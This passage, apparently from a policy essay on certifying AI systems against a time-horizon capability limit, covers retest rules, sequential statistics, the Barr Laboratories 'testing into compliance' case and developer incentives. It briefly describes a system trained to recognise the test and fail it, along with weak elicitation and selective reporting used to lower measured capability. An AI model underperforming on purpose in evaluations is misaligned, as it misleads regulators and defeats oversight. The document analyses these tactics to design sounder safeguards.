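Pooling means combining every evaluation of a system instead of keeping only the best one. Suppose the invented system, first measured at 6 hours, takes two more tests of the same size with new tasks and gets 9 hours and 4.3 hours. The last result would pass on its own. The three results average 6.1 hours on the doubling scale, with a standard error of 0.29 doublings. The upper bound is 8.6 hours, which is above the limit, so the system fails.

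Pooling only partly solves the problem if the developer can stop testing as soon as the combined result passes. A system at the limit then has about an 8% chance of passing if the pooled data are checked up to two times, and 13% if they are checked up to five times. The staged certificate described earlier has this flaw, because a system that misses a full certificate at the first evaluation can still get one at the second.

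The remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% among them. The medical statistician Stuart Pocock published a method for this in a 1977 paper on clinical trials, which *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) cites alongside newer methods. A simple version assigns 1% to the first look, after 80 task families, and 4% to the second, after 160. The passing lines are then 3.5 hours and 5.2 hours. Assigning 2.5% to each look gives 4.0 and 4.9 hours. A single test with all 160 families would have a line of 5.3 hours, so keeping most of the 5% for the second look makes that look only slightly stricter than a single test.

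### Intervals that stay valid whenever testing stops

Planning in advance when to check the results is awkward if nobody knows how long testing will last. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the amount of data was chosen beforehand. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) calls peeking at the data to choose the sample size a well-known form of "p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result.

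A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each amount of data, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. So the tester can check the results as often as they like and stop for any reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) says its method allows this with no assumptions about the stopping rule.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on checking explanations of how AI models work internally, gives a simple way to build one. It spends a shrinking part of the permitted error at each step. Applied to a horizon test in batches of 80 new families, the error spent at look k is

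5% × 6 / (π² × k²)

The amounts add up to 5% even if testing never ends, because the sum of 1/k² over all whole numbers is π²/6. At each look, the tester combines all the results so far and uses the amount for that look to set the passing line. This version assumes that the errors are normal on the doubling scale:

| Look | Families so far | Error spent | Line for one planned test of this size | Line with repeated looks |
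|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 3.0% | 4.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 2 | 160 | 0.8% | 5.3 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 3 | 240 | 0.3% | 5.7 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 4 | 320 | 0.2% | 6.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 5 | 400 | 0.1% | 6.2 hours | 5.0 hours |

Suppose the invented system's second and third evaluations had given 3.5 and 4 hours. The combined estimate would be 6 hours after the first evaluation, 4.6 after the second and 4.4 after the third. The system would fail twice and then pass, and the developer would have gained no unfair advantage by continuing to test.

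Being free to stop at any time requires much more testing near the limit. A combined estimate that stayed at 6 hours would not pass until the 23rd look, after more than 1,800 families, although 400 would have been enough in a single planned test. More refined methods need less extra testing. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' answers to choose which questions to ask next, while keeping the interval valid at every step. Two or three planned looks seem the better choice for certification, because the developer can usually say in advance how much testing it will pay for.

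Both methods require someone to keep a record of every evaluation, because neither works if the developer can leave out an evaluation that went badly or start again with a fresh 5% chance of error after each failure.

### Barr Laboratories and "testing into compliance"

This problem came up in a court case about tablets made by Barr Laboratories, a generic drug manufacturer. Barr tested samples from each batch before selling it. For many drugs, the measured amount of active ingredient had to be between 90% and 110% of the amount on the label. The government sued on behalf of the FDA in June 1992, alleging among other things that Barr threw out failing results when later tests passed.

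In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, the government argued that a single failing result was enough to reject a batch unless the company could show that the result was invalid. Barr argued that a batch failed only if further tests confirmed the result. In February 1993, Judge Alfred Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey rejected both positions. He thought the government's rule was extreme because it would condemn a batch for one bad tablet in a million, but he also found Barr's retesting procedure unacceptable.

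When Barr's investigation of a failing result was inconclusive, two more analysts tested the same sample. If both new results passed and the average of all three was within the limits, Barr released the batch. A batch with results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass, even though all three are so close to 90 that the true value could easily be below it. Wolin ruled that Barr could not rely on two passes out of three. He set no universal number of retests, but noted an FDA inspector's evidence that five passes out of six would not be enough and that seven out of eight might be.

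Wolin required an investigation before any retest. Retesting had to stop at a point fixed in advance, and if a batch's results were still unsatisfactory then, the company had to reject it. The company also had to keep failures it could not explain in the studies it used to show that its manufacturing process was reliable.

Wolin ordered the recall of 12 of the 15 batches the government had challenged. In one of them, a tablet among the first ten tested had only 64.8% of the intended codeine. Barr tested fifty more, which all passed, and sold the batch. Wolin did not accept that the fifty passes cancelled the failure, because the product had a history of uneven tablets and nothing suggested that the first ten were unrepresentative. He spared another batch whose failures Barr had investigated thoroughly and traced to unrelated causes. Barr also had to stop distributing 24 products until it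 completed new studies of how it made them.

A later consent order made concealment harder. According to Pink Sheet, a pharmaceutical trade publication, the order required Barr to report every failing or inconclusive result to the FDA for two years after the agency approved a product's new study, unless Barr could clearly document a laboratory error.

In its guidance on out-of-specification results, last revised in 2022, the FDA objects to "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until it passes and then disregarding the failures without a scientific reason. Companies should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it after seeing results. They may void a result only if they have documented an event in the test that could reasonably have caused it.

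The guidance leaves room for judgment. In one of its examples, a drug first measures 89.5%, and seven retests all give about 99%. If a full investigation finds no error in the laboratory or the factory, and the product's other results are good, the company might still release the batch, but it keeps the 89.5% result in the record.

An article in BioPharm International disputes that the case improved matters, calling some of Wolin's conclusions "peculiar" and arguing that the FDA's response turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one. But it also calls testing into compliance the most significant abuse of statistics in the field.

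### A retest rule for time horizons

Pooling repeated evaluations gives a better estimate of a time horizon, which is already a summary of performance over many tasks. The FDA warns against averaging a failing result with later passes, but its concern is that an average can hide differences between tablets, and a strong tablet elsewhere in the batch doesn't help a patient who gets a weak one. The laboratory should still report each result separately, because a wide spread could mean that it has understated the standard error.

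A rule based on the Barr case could work like this:

1. The developer registers each evaluation with the regulator before the first run. Every registered evaluation counts, including any that the developer abandons.
2. After a failed or inconclusive result, the laboratory looks for a fault before it tests again.
3. The laboratory voids results only for a documented fault, such as a crashed tool, and repeats the affected runs. It keeps the originals on file.
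4. If it finds no fault, the next evaluation uses new task families. The verdict depends on all valid results together, with passing lines from an error budget that the regulator fixed at the start.
5. After the last planned evaluation, the default verdict applies. An unchanged system cannot get a fresh error budget by going to another laboratory.

The second step could introduce its own bias, because a developer seeking clearance would want reviewers to look for faults only in evaluations that gave long horizons. Reviewers should check the same number of runs in every evaluation, before they know the verdict.

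### How tasks wear out

The retest rule requires fresh task families, but a laboratory that has paid thousands of dollars for each task will want to reuse it. Tasks lose value through leakage, when a task or its solution enters a model's training data or appears on the web, and through adaptation, when a developer uses earlier scores to decide what to change.

Barry's comparison of METR's public and private tasks gave no clear evidence of leakage. But a system can improve on a test without training on its tasks. Short descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems.

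Leakage of this kind usually makes a horizon look too long, which hurts a developer that wants clearance. It is also a problem for the regulator, because it causes false classifications and because a developer could train a system that recognises the test to fail it. METR keeps many tasks private and, for models with public weights, uses only hosting companies that do not retain its data. A developer that runs its own model receives the text of every task during the test, so secrecy depends on a contract or on controlled computers.

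*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a way to limit adaptation. An analyst works freely with one data set, while an algorithm called Thresholdout controls access to another, the holdout. When the analyst asks about a result, the algorithm compares the figures from the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the figure from the analyst's own data, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and counts the answer against a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

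A laboratory could do the same with a public practice set and a secret test set, and retire the secret tasks once the budget ran out. But horizon tests have few tasks. In the paper's formula, a budget ten times as large needs ten times as much data or ten times as much noise to keep the same protection. With about 80 families, the laboratory could give very few useful answers.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes limiting the information further, to a yes or no. If a laboratory tells a developer only whether each version passed, every result before the first pass is a fail, so the developer could have planned all its submissions in advance. If every version submitted is at or above the limit, the chance that any passes is at most the number of submissions times the error allowed for each. To keep the total to at most 5% over ten submissions, the error allowed for each would be 0.5%, and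 the passing line would be 3.2 hours.

This secrecy conflicts with the earlier proposal to print the upper bound on every certificate, and makes it harder for a developer to challenge a refusal. A compromise is to give the full results to the regulator and an independent reviewer immediately, and publish them once the tasks are retired.

A laboratory should replace some of the tasks after a set number of tests, which is safer than waiting for proof that they have leaked, because that proof would be hard to get. If the laboratory split an 80-family test evenly between old and new tasks, the difference between the two horizons would have a standard error of about one doubling, so it would have to be at least fourfold to be statistically significant.

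### Which changes need a new certificate

Barr argued that the FDA had approved the company's procedures when it approved the drugs. Wolin replied that approval could not protect a process that kept producing failures. He noted that approval often rested on a small batch, and that full production could reveal new problems. A horizon certificate has the same weakness if the developer tests a system with a small token budget and then sells it with a large one.

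The amount of new evidence should depend on what changed:

| Change | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A new model or a large further training run | A full test |
| A short round of training, a new scaffold or new tools | A comparison with the certified version on the same tasks, or a full test if that is inconclusive |
| A larger token budget | New attempts at the tasks on which runs had used up the old budget |
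| A corrected analysis or new human times | A recalculation from the stored results of every affected certificate |

The decision to retest should depend more on how much a change affects the score than on what the change is called, since a new scaffold can matter as much as a new model. If the token budget increases, the laboratory can usually keep the results of successful runs and spend its money on the unfinished ones. It should also repeat a few finished runs, because a system that knows it has more tokens may work differently from the start.

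Correcting the analysis requires no new runs, but it can change the result for both cleared and refused systems. METR's correction in March 2026 lowered some models' horizons by 20%. A correction of that size would clear a system refused at 5 hours if its standard error stayed the same. Whether a correction raises or lowers a horizon can also depend on the success rate in the rule. METR (2026) suggests that removing the noise in human times would probably shorten the strongest models' 50% horizons but could lengthen 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, though both effects are very uncertain. The regulator should recalculate every affected certificate on the same day and give developers a short period to respond, whether or not the change helps them.

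### Testing only the change

Comparing an updated system with the certified version on the same tasks takes less work than a full test. According to a METR (2026) note on the limits of time horizons, error bars are "a bit smaller" for comparisons between models. For two versions of one model, they could be much smaller. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which a tester collects human labels one at a time until it is clear whether an update improved a model's accuracy, worsened it or left it within a set tolerance. For a horizon limit, the tester needs only evidence that the gain is small enough.

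Suppose a system passed with a measured horizon of 4 hours and an upper bound of 7.2 hours. The laboratory then runs the certified and updated versions six more times each on every task. If the update affects all tasks equally, the error from the choice of tasks cancels out of the comparison, and the measured gain has a standard error of 0.2 doublings. Combining this with the original standard error of 0.51 doublings gives 0.55, so the updated version keeps the certificate if its measured gain is no more than 7%.

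An update that changes nothing has a 69% chance of meeting that condition. With 24 runs per task instead of six, the permitted gain rises to 11% and the chance of meeting the condition rises to 93%. Repeat runs are therefore much more useful here than in a full test. At the earlier estimate of $40 per run, they would cost about $160,000 for each version.

To prevent the drift described earlier, each new version must be compared with the version that took the full test. Eleven updates that each added 7% would raise a system's time horizon from 4 hours to 8.4 hours, but under this rule the second update would already need a full test.

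Full tests do not completely prevent this either. If a developer submitted new versions with true horizons of 8, 8.5, 9, 9.5 and 10 hours, and each took an independent test, the chance of at least one pass would be about 13%. The regulator should therefore look at the whole series of results, not only the latest. A pass that follows several failures by weaker versions should lead to an investigation before the laboratory issues a certificate.

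Comparing a new version with the certified one works better for repairs and minor adjustments than for real upgrades. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by 7% in about twelve days.

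## How each rule changes what developers test

A developer chooses which versions to submit and how many tasks to pay for. Whether a larger test helps the developer depends on which bound the regulator compares with the limit.

Suppose the regulator classifies a system as above the limit only when the lower bound on its time horizon exceeds 8 hours. A system measured at 12 hours, with the invented test's standard error of 0.51 doublings, has a lower bound of 6.7 hours, so the regulator doesn't classify it that way. If the developer paid for four times as many independent tasks and the measurement stayed at 12 hours, the lower bound would rise to 9.0 hours, and the regulator could classify the system as above the limit.

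The incentive reverses if the regulator clears a system only when its upper bound is below 8 hours. A system measured at 5 hours fails with the small test, which gives an upper bound of 8.9 hours, and passes with the large one, which gives 6.7.

Developers have to choose the size of the test before they know the reading. The table therefore starts from the true horizon and gives the chance that a system stays out of the regulated class:

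| Rule | 12 hours, small test | 12 hours, large test | 5 hours, small test | 5 hours, large test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated only if the lower bound is above 8 | 69% | 26% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Point estimate decides | 13% | 1% | 91% | Over 99% |
| Cleared only if the upper bound is below 8 | 0.3% | Under 0.01% | 38% | 85% |

Under a point-estimate rule, a more precise test helps developers below the limit and hurts those above it. The developer at 5 hours already has a 91% chance of passing the small test, so it gains little by paying for more tasks. The developer at 12 hours wants the smallest test allowed. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, prove a similar result for a regulator that uses significance tests. They show that a company whose product is below the required standard always picks the smallest sample the regulator permits. A minimum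 test size is therefore useful under every rule, but it is least necessary under the upper-bound rule, where a system above the limit has very little chance of passing a small test.

The upper-bound rule also gives rich developers a considerable advantage, because they can afford the large test. With that test, a system can have a true horizon of up to about 5.2 hours and still have at least an 80% chance of passing, compared with about 3.3 hours with the small test.

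### Testing as a screen for applicants

Economists have studied a similar problem in drug approval, where a company often knows more about its product than the regulator does. In the model that Tetenov (2014) presents in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, the regulator announces a test, and the company then decides whether to pay for a trial. A company with a bad product gains on average by applying only if

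chance of approval × benefit from approval > cost of the trial

The regulator can deter bad products by setting the error rate below the trial's cost divided by the benefit from approval.

In the simplest version, the company knows how good its product is, cares only about its average profit and can't influence the data except by paying for the trial. The regulator knows the cost and the benefit, and commits to its rule in advance. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, shows that this rule protects a regulator who has no idea how many bad products companies might propose. He puts the resulting error rate at around 15% for an average Phase III drug trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval. A regulator who expects some good products should be more lenient.

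The value of approval can determine whether a company tests a drug it knows is ineffective. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. Giving ineffective drugs only a 0.5% chance of approval would make testing them unprofitable again.

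Bates and colleagues also estimate what a company would gain by submitting a placebo to the FDA, assuming that trials cost $50 million and approval is worth $10 billion. If the FDA requires two successful trials, a placebo has a 0.0625% chance of approval, and the company loses money on average. If one success in two trials is enough, the chance is about 5% and the company gains $444 million on average. The FDA is usually stricter, though it has approved a drug on one success and one failure.

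### An error rate for the 8-hour limit

Under a horizon limit, unlike drug approval, a developer can still sell a system that fails the test if the developer accepts the duties. Clearance is therefore worth only the cost and delay it avoids, not the whole profit from the system.

Suppose that 300 shared 8-hour tasks already exist, so that a test costs about $72,000 and has a standard error of 0.167 doublings. The next table considers a developer that knows its system is exactly at the limit. For three invented values of clearance, it gives the highest error rate that would deter this developer, and the fee that would deter it if the error rate stayed at 5%:

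| Value of clearance | Highest error rate that deters | Passing line at that rate | Chance that a 6-hour system passes | Fee needed at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 7.2% | 6.8 hours | 85% | None |
| $10 million | 0.72% | 6.0 hours | 52% | $430,000 |
| $100 million | 0.072% | 5.5 hours | 24% | $4.9 million |

Shared tasks make testing cheap, which also makes bluffing cheap. A stricter error rate would solve this, but it would also lower 6-hour systems' chance of passing, which is 80% at the 5% rate. A fee is better for the developers of these systems. If clearance is worth $10 million and an application costs $500,000 in total, the developer of a 6-hour system still gains $7.5 million on average by applying.

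The fee should rise with the value of clearance, because a flat fee of $430,000 would keep out a small company for which clearance of a 6-hour system is worth $600,000. No regulator knows these values exactly. Regulators could start with developers' own estimates of their compliance costs, though developers would have a reason to understate them once the fee depended on the estimates.

A fee can't replace the test. Tetenov shows that if companies know their products' quality and can choose how much to spend, the regulator could in principle ignore the data and approve anyone who spends enough, but only if good products earn more from approval than bad ones. Under a horizon limit, a 16-hour system would probably gain more from clearance than a 6-hour one, so a fee alone would attract the wrong applicants. The test counters this because systems with longer horizons are less likely to pass.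 With the standard error of 0.51, the chance of clearance falls from 5% for an 8-hour system to 0.3% for a 12-hour one, so clearance would have to be worth about 19 times as much for the 12-hour system to make taking the test equally attractive.

The arithmetic also assumes that developers care only about average profit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) finds that the regulator's actual error rate depends on companies' attitudes to risk and on what they already know. A cautious bluffer is easier to deter than the formula implies, but a start-up about to run out of money might take a bet that loses money on average.

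*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) proposes that regulators infer a company's private beliefs about its product from its decision to apply, instead of assuming a prior. If an application cost $500,000, the decision to submit one would be some evidence that the developer expects its system to pass.

For staged certificates, the regulator has to consider developers that stop testing whenever the results look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, measure the evidence by a running score whose average is at most 1 for a bad applicant, whenever it stops. A bad applicant's chance of ever reaching a score of a is then at most 1/a. The regulator attaches a reward to each of several scores, and bluffing doesn't pay as long as

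(reward 1 / score 1) + (reward 2 / score 2) + … ≤ cost of entry

If entry costs $500,000, the regulator could grant provisional rights worth $5 million at a score of 20 and further rights worth $25 million at a score of 100. Each stage uses $250,000 of the allowance.

### When a strict standard discourages research

So far we have assumed that the developer knows its system's horizon. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies a company that starts with no more information than the regulator. The company pays for research bit by bit, and everyone sees the results. It stops when the evidence is good enough for approval, or so poor that more research isn't worth the cost.

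The regulator in this model wants information but doesn't pay for it. If the regulator can keep asking for more, it sets too high a standard, and the company gives up too early. Both sides do better if the regulator commits in advance to a more lenient standard. When research is costly enough, society does better still if the company can submit a single request that the regulator must accept or reject without demanding further research.

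Hossain and colleagues find that a strict threshold also keeps companies from submitting some good products. Loosening the threshold doesn't always help, because a company may respond by running a smaller trial, which can lower its chance of passing.

Tetenov's model favours strictness and Henry and Ottaviani's favours leniency, so a regulator has to judge which describes its applicants better. A large developer has usually run its own evaluations, and a $72,000 test costs little compared with a clearance worth $10 million, so bluffing is the greater danger with large developers. A small developer that had to commission hundreds of new tasks might well abandon a system that is below the limit. Shared tasks would help the small developer, and the large one would still pay the test fee.

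### Cheaper ways to get a low reading

All of these models assume the data are honest. But a developer can lower a system's measured horizon through weak elicitation, and this is more likely to secure a pass when the test is precise. Suppose a system is exactly at the 8-hour limit, and a poor scaffold lowers its measured horizon by half a doubling. Under the upper-bound rule, its chance of passing rises from 5% to 25% if the standard error is 0.51 doublings, and to 91% if it is 0.167. A regulator that rewards large tests without checking elicitation would therefore make this cheating more reliable. Checking is hard, since current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

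Selective reporting is simpler. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the market for AI evaluations and models company reporting by assuming that each developer publishes its best score so far. Under an upper limit, the same habit would lead developers to report their lowest horizon. But they would still want customers to think their systems are capable, so a regulator could compare each application with the company's advertising with very little effort.

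A developer could also combine models. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that a regulator who sees only a system's results cannot both deter every non-compliant provider and attract every compliant one unless every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. A rule with several limits can easily fail this condition. Suppose a rule bars any system that succeeds at more than half of 8-hour tasks in either software or cybersecurity. One model succeeds at 60% of the software tasks and 30% of the cybersecurity tasks, and another does the reverse. Each breaks one limit, but a service that picks between them with equal probability succeeds at 45% of both and passes. The regulator can prevent this by certifying each model separately.

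Some developers would test less. If the regulator has to prove that a system is above the limit, a voluntary evaluation can only hurt the developer. If the developer has to prove that its system is below the limit, a company whose system is clearly above it has no reason to find out by how much. In either case, the public could lose measurements of the strongest systems, which METR now makes largely with developers' cooperation. A legislature could reduce this loss by barring the regulator from classifying a system based solely on voluntary research, while letting it order its own test.

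### Readings just under the limit

When a small difference in a measurement has large consequences, measurements tend to bunch on the favourable side of the threshold. American fuel-economy policy has such thresholds, including those in a tax on inefficient cars that rises in jumps as fuel economy falls. In *Car Notches* (2012), the economists James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found that carmakers fine-tuned their cars' ratings to just qualify for better treatment.

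In the Indian state of Gujarat, much of the bunching came from false readings. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

AI developers could aim just below a limit, as carmakers did, either through how they train a system or by releasing a smaller model. A developer that keeps its system's time horizon at 7.5 hours complies with an 8-hour limit. But if many developers do this, wrong verdicts become more common, because tests are least reliable close to the limit.

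Noise would hide this kind of bunching. If every developer built a system with a true horizon of exactly 7.5 hours, 95% of honest readings from the invented test would fall between about 3.75 and 15 hours, and only about 15% between 7 and 8. A regulator that uses point estimates should therefore suspect that developers are choosing among results or adjusting their tests if half of its readings fall between 7 and 8 hours. A regulator that uses the upper-bound rule should look for the same pattern just below 4.5 hours.

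### What the remedies fix and what they cost

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What it leaves unsolved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption that a system is above the limit until tested | Avoiding tests, or choosing imprecise ones | Weak elicitation | Safe systems have to pay for a test |
| Registration of tests | Hiding bad results | Unofficial trial runs inside the company | Little money, some loss of secrecy |
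| Independent testers | Pressure on testers to please the developer | Dependence on the developer for access | Staff, and security for the models |
| Fees that fund shared tasks | Bluffing, and small developers' lack of tasks | The real value of clearance is uncertain | A burden on small applicants if the fee is flat |
| Random audits | Cheating that a first test missed | Systems that no one audits | A second full test each time |
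| Penalties for later discoveries | Concealment | Companies too poor to pay | Honest developers may be punished for noise |

The presumption changes developers' testing the most, because an imprecise result no longer helps them. The short screening test proposed earlier would keep testing costs low for obviously weak systems.

Some evidence on registration comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Researchers began registering their main outcome in advance in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed too, including the treatments that doctors gave to the comparison groups.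 For horizon tests, registration works best if the tasks are secret. Otherwise a developer can rehearse on them privately and register only the version it expects to pass.

Duflo and colleagues tested the case for independent testers in an experiment with factories in Gujarat. For a random group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment combined several changes, so it can't show which mattered most, but a horizon regulator could copy all of them.

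Dave and colleagues note that AI evaluators may also face conflicts of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them, and that a group of third-party evaluators has proposed minimum conditions covering model access, pay that depends on results, and recusal. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, hiding the tasks brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few, which is a reason not to rely on secret tasks alone. The researchers present this result as a hypothesis to investigate, not a prediction.

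Fees could pay for the tasks. At the earlier estimate of $2,900 per task, a $430,000 fee would fund about 150 new 8-hour tasks, or half of the shared set. The regulator should charge the same fee whatever the verdict, so that it gains nothing by clearing a system.

Audits deter more cheating if developers don't know when to expect them. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether companies have removed people's data from AI systems, points to unannounced inspections by EU and French data-protection authorities. In its model, more intensive auditing catches more violations but costs more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines increase investment in safety without public money, but reduce profits from adopting AI and so might slow adoption. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, but use public money.

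Penalties work poorly if they depend on harm alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers would be unable to pay damages, but expects them to often escape liability for harms involving several AI systems because causation is hard to prove. A penalty for a false certificate avoids this problem because the regulator need only prove what the developer did or what the system could do.

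If the penalty depends on the horizon, measurement error makes it very expensive. Suppose clearance is worth $10 million, the regulator audits one cleared system in ten, and a developer knows that its cleared system has a horizon of 12 hours. To impose a fine, the regulator has to show that the lower bound is above 8 hours. An audit with a standard error of 0.51 doublings would show this 31% of the time, so the fine has to exceed

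$10 million / (0.1 × 0.31) = about $320 million

An audit with four times as many tasks would succeed 74% of the time, and a fine of about $135 million would be enough. A small company couldn't pay either amount.

Fines this large would also fall on developers that did nothing wrong. A system barely below the limit has almost a 5% chance of failing an audit, so its developer would face an expected fine of about $1.6 million. If an audit finds a longer horizon but no misconduct, the developer should therefore lose the certificate and take on the ordinary duties. The regulator should reserve heavy penalties for developers that hid a test or knew of a better configuration when they signed the attestation.
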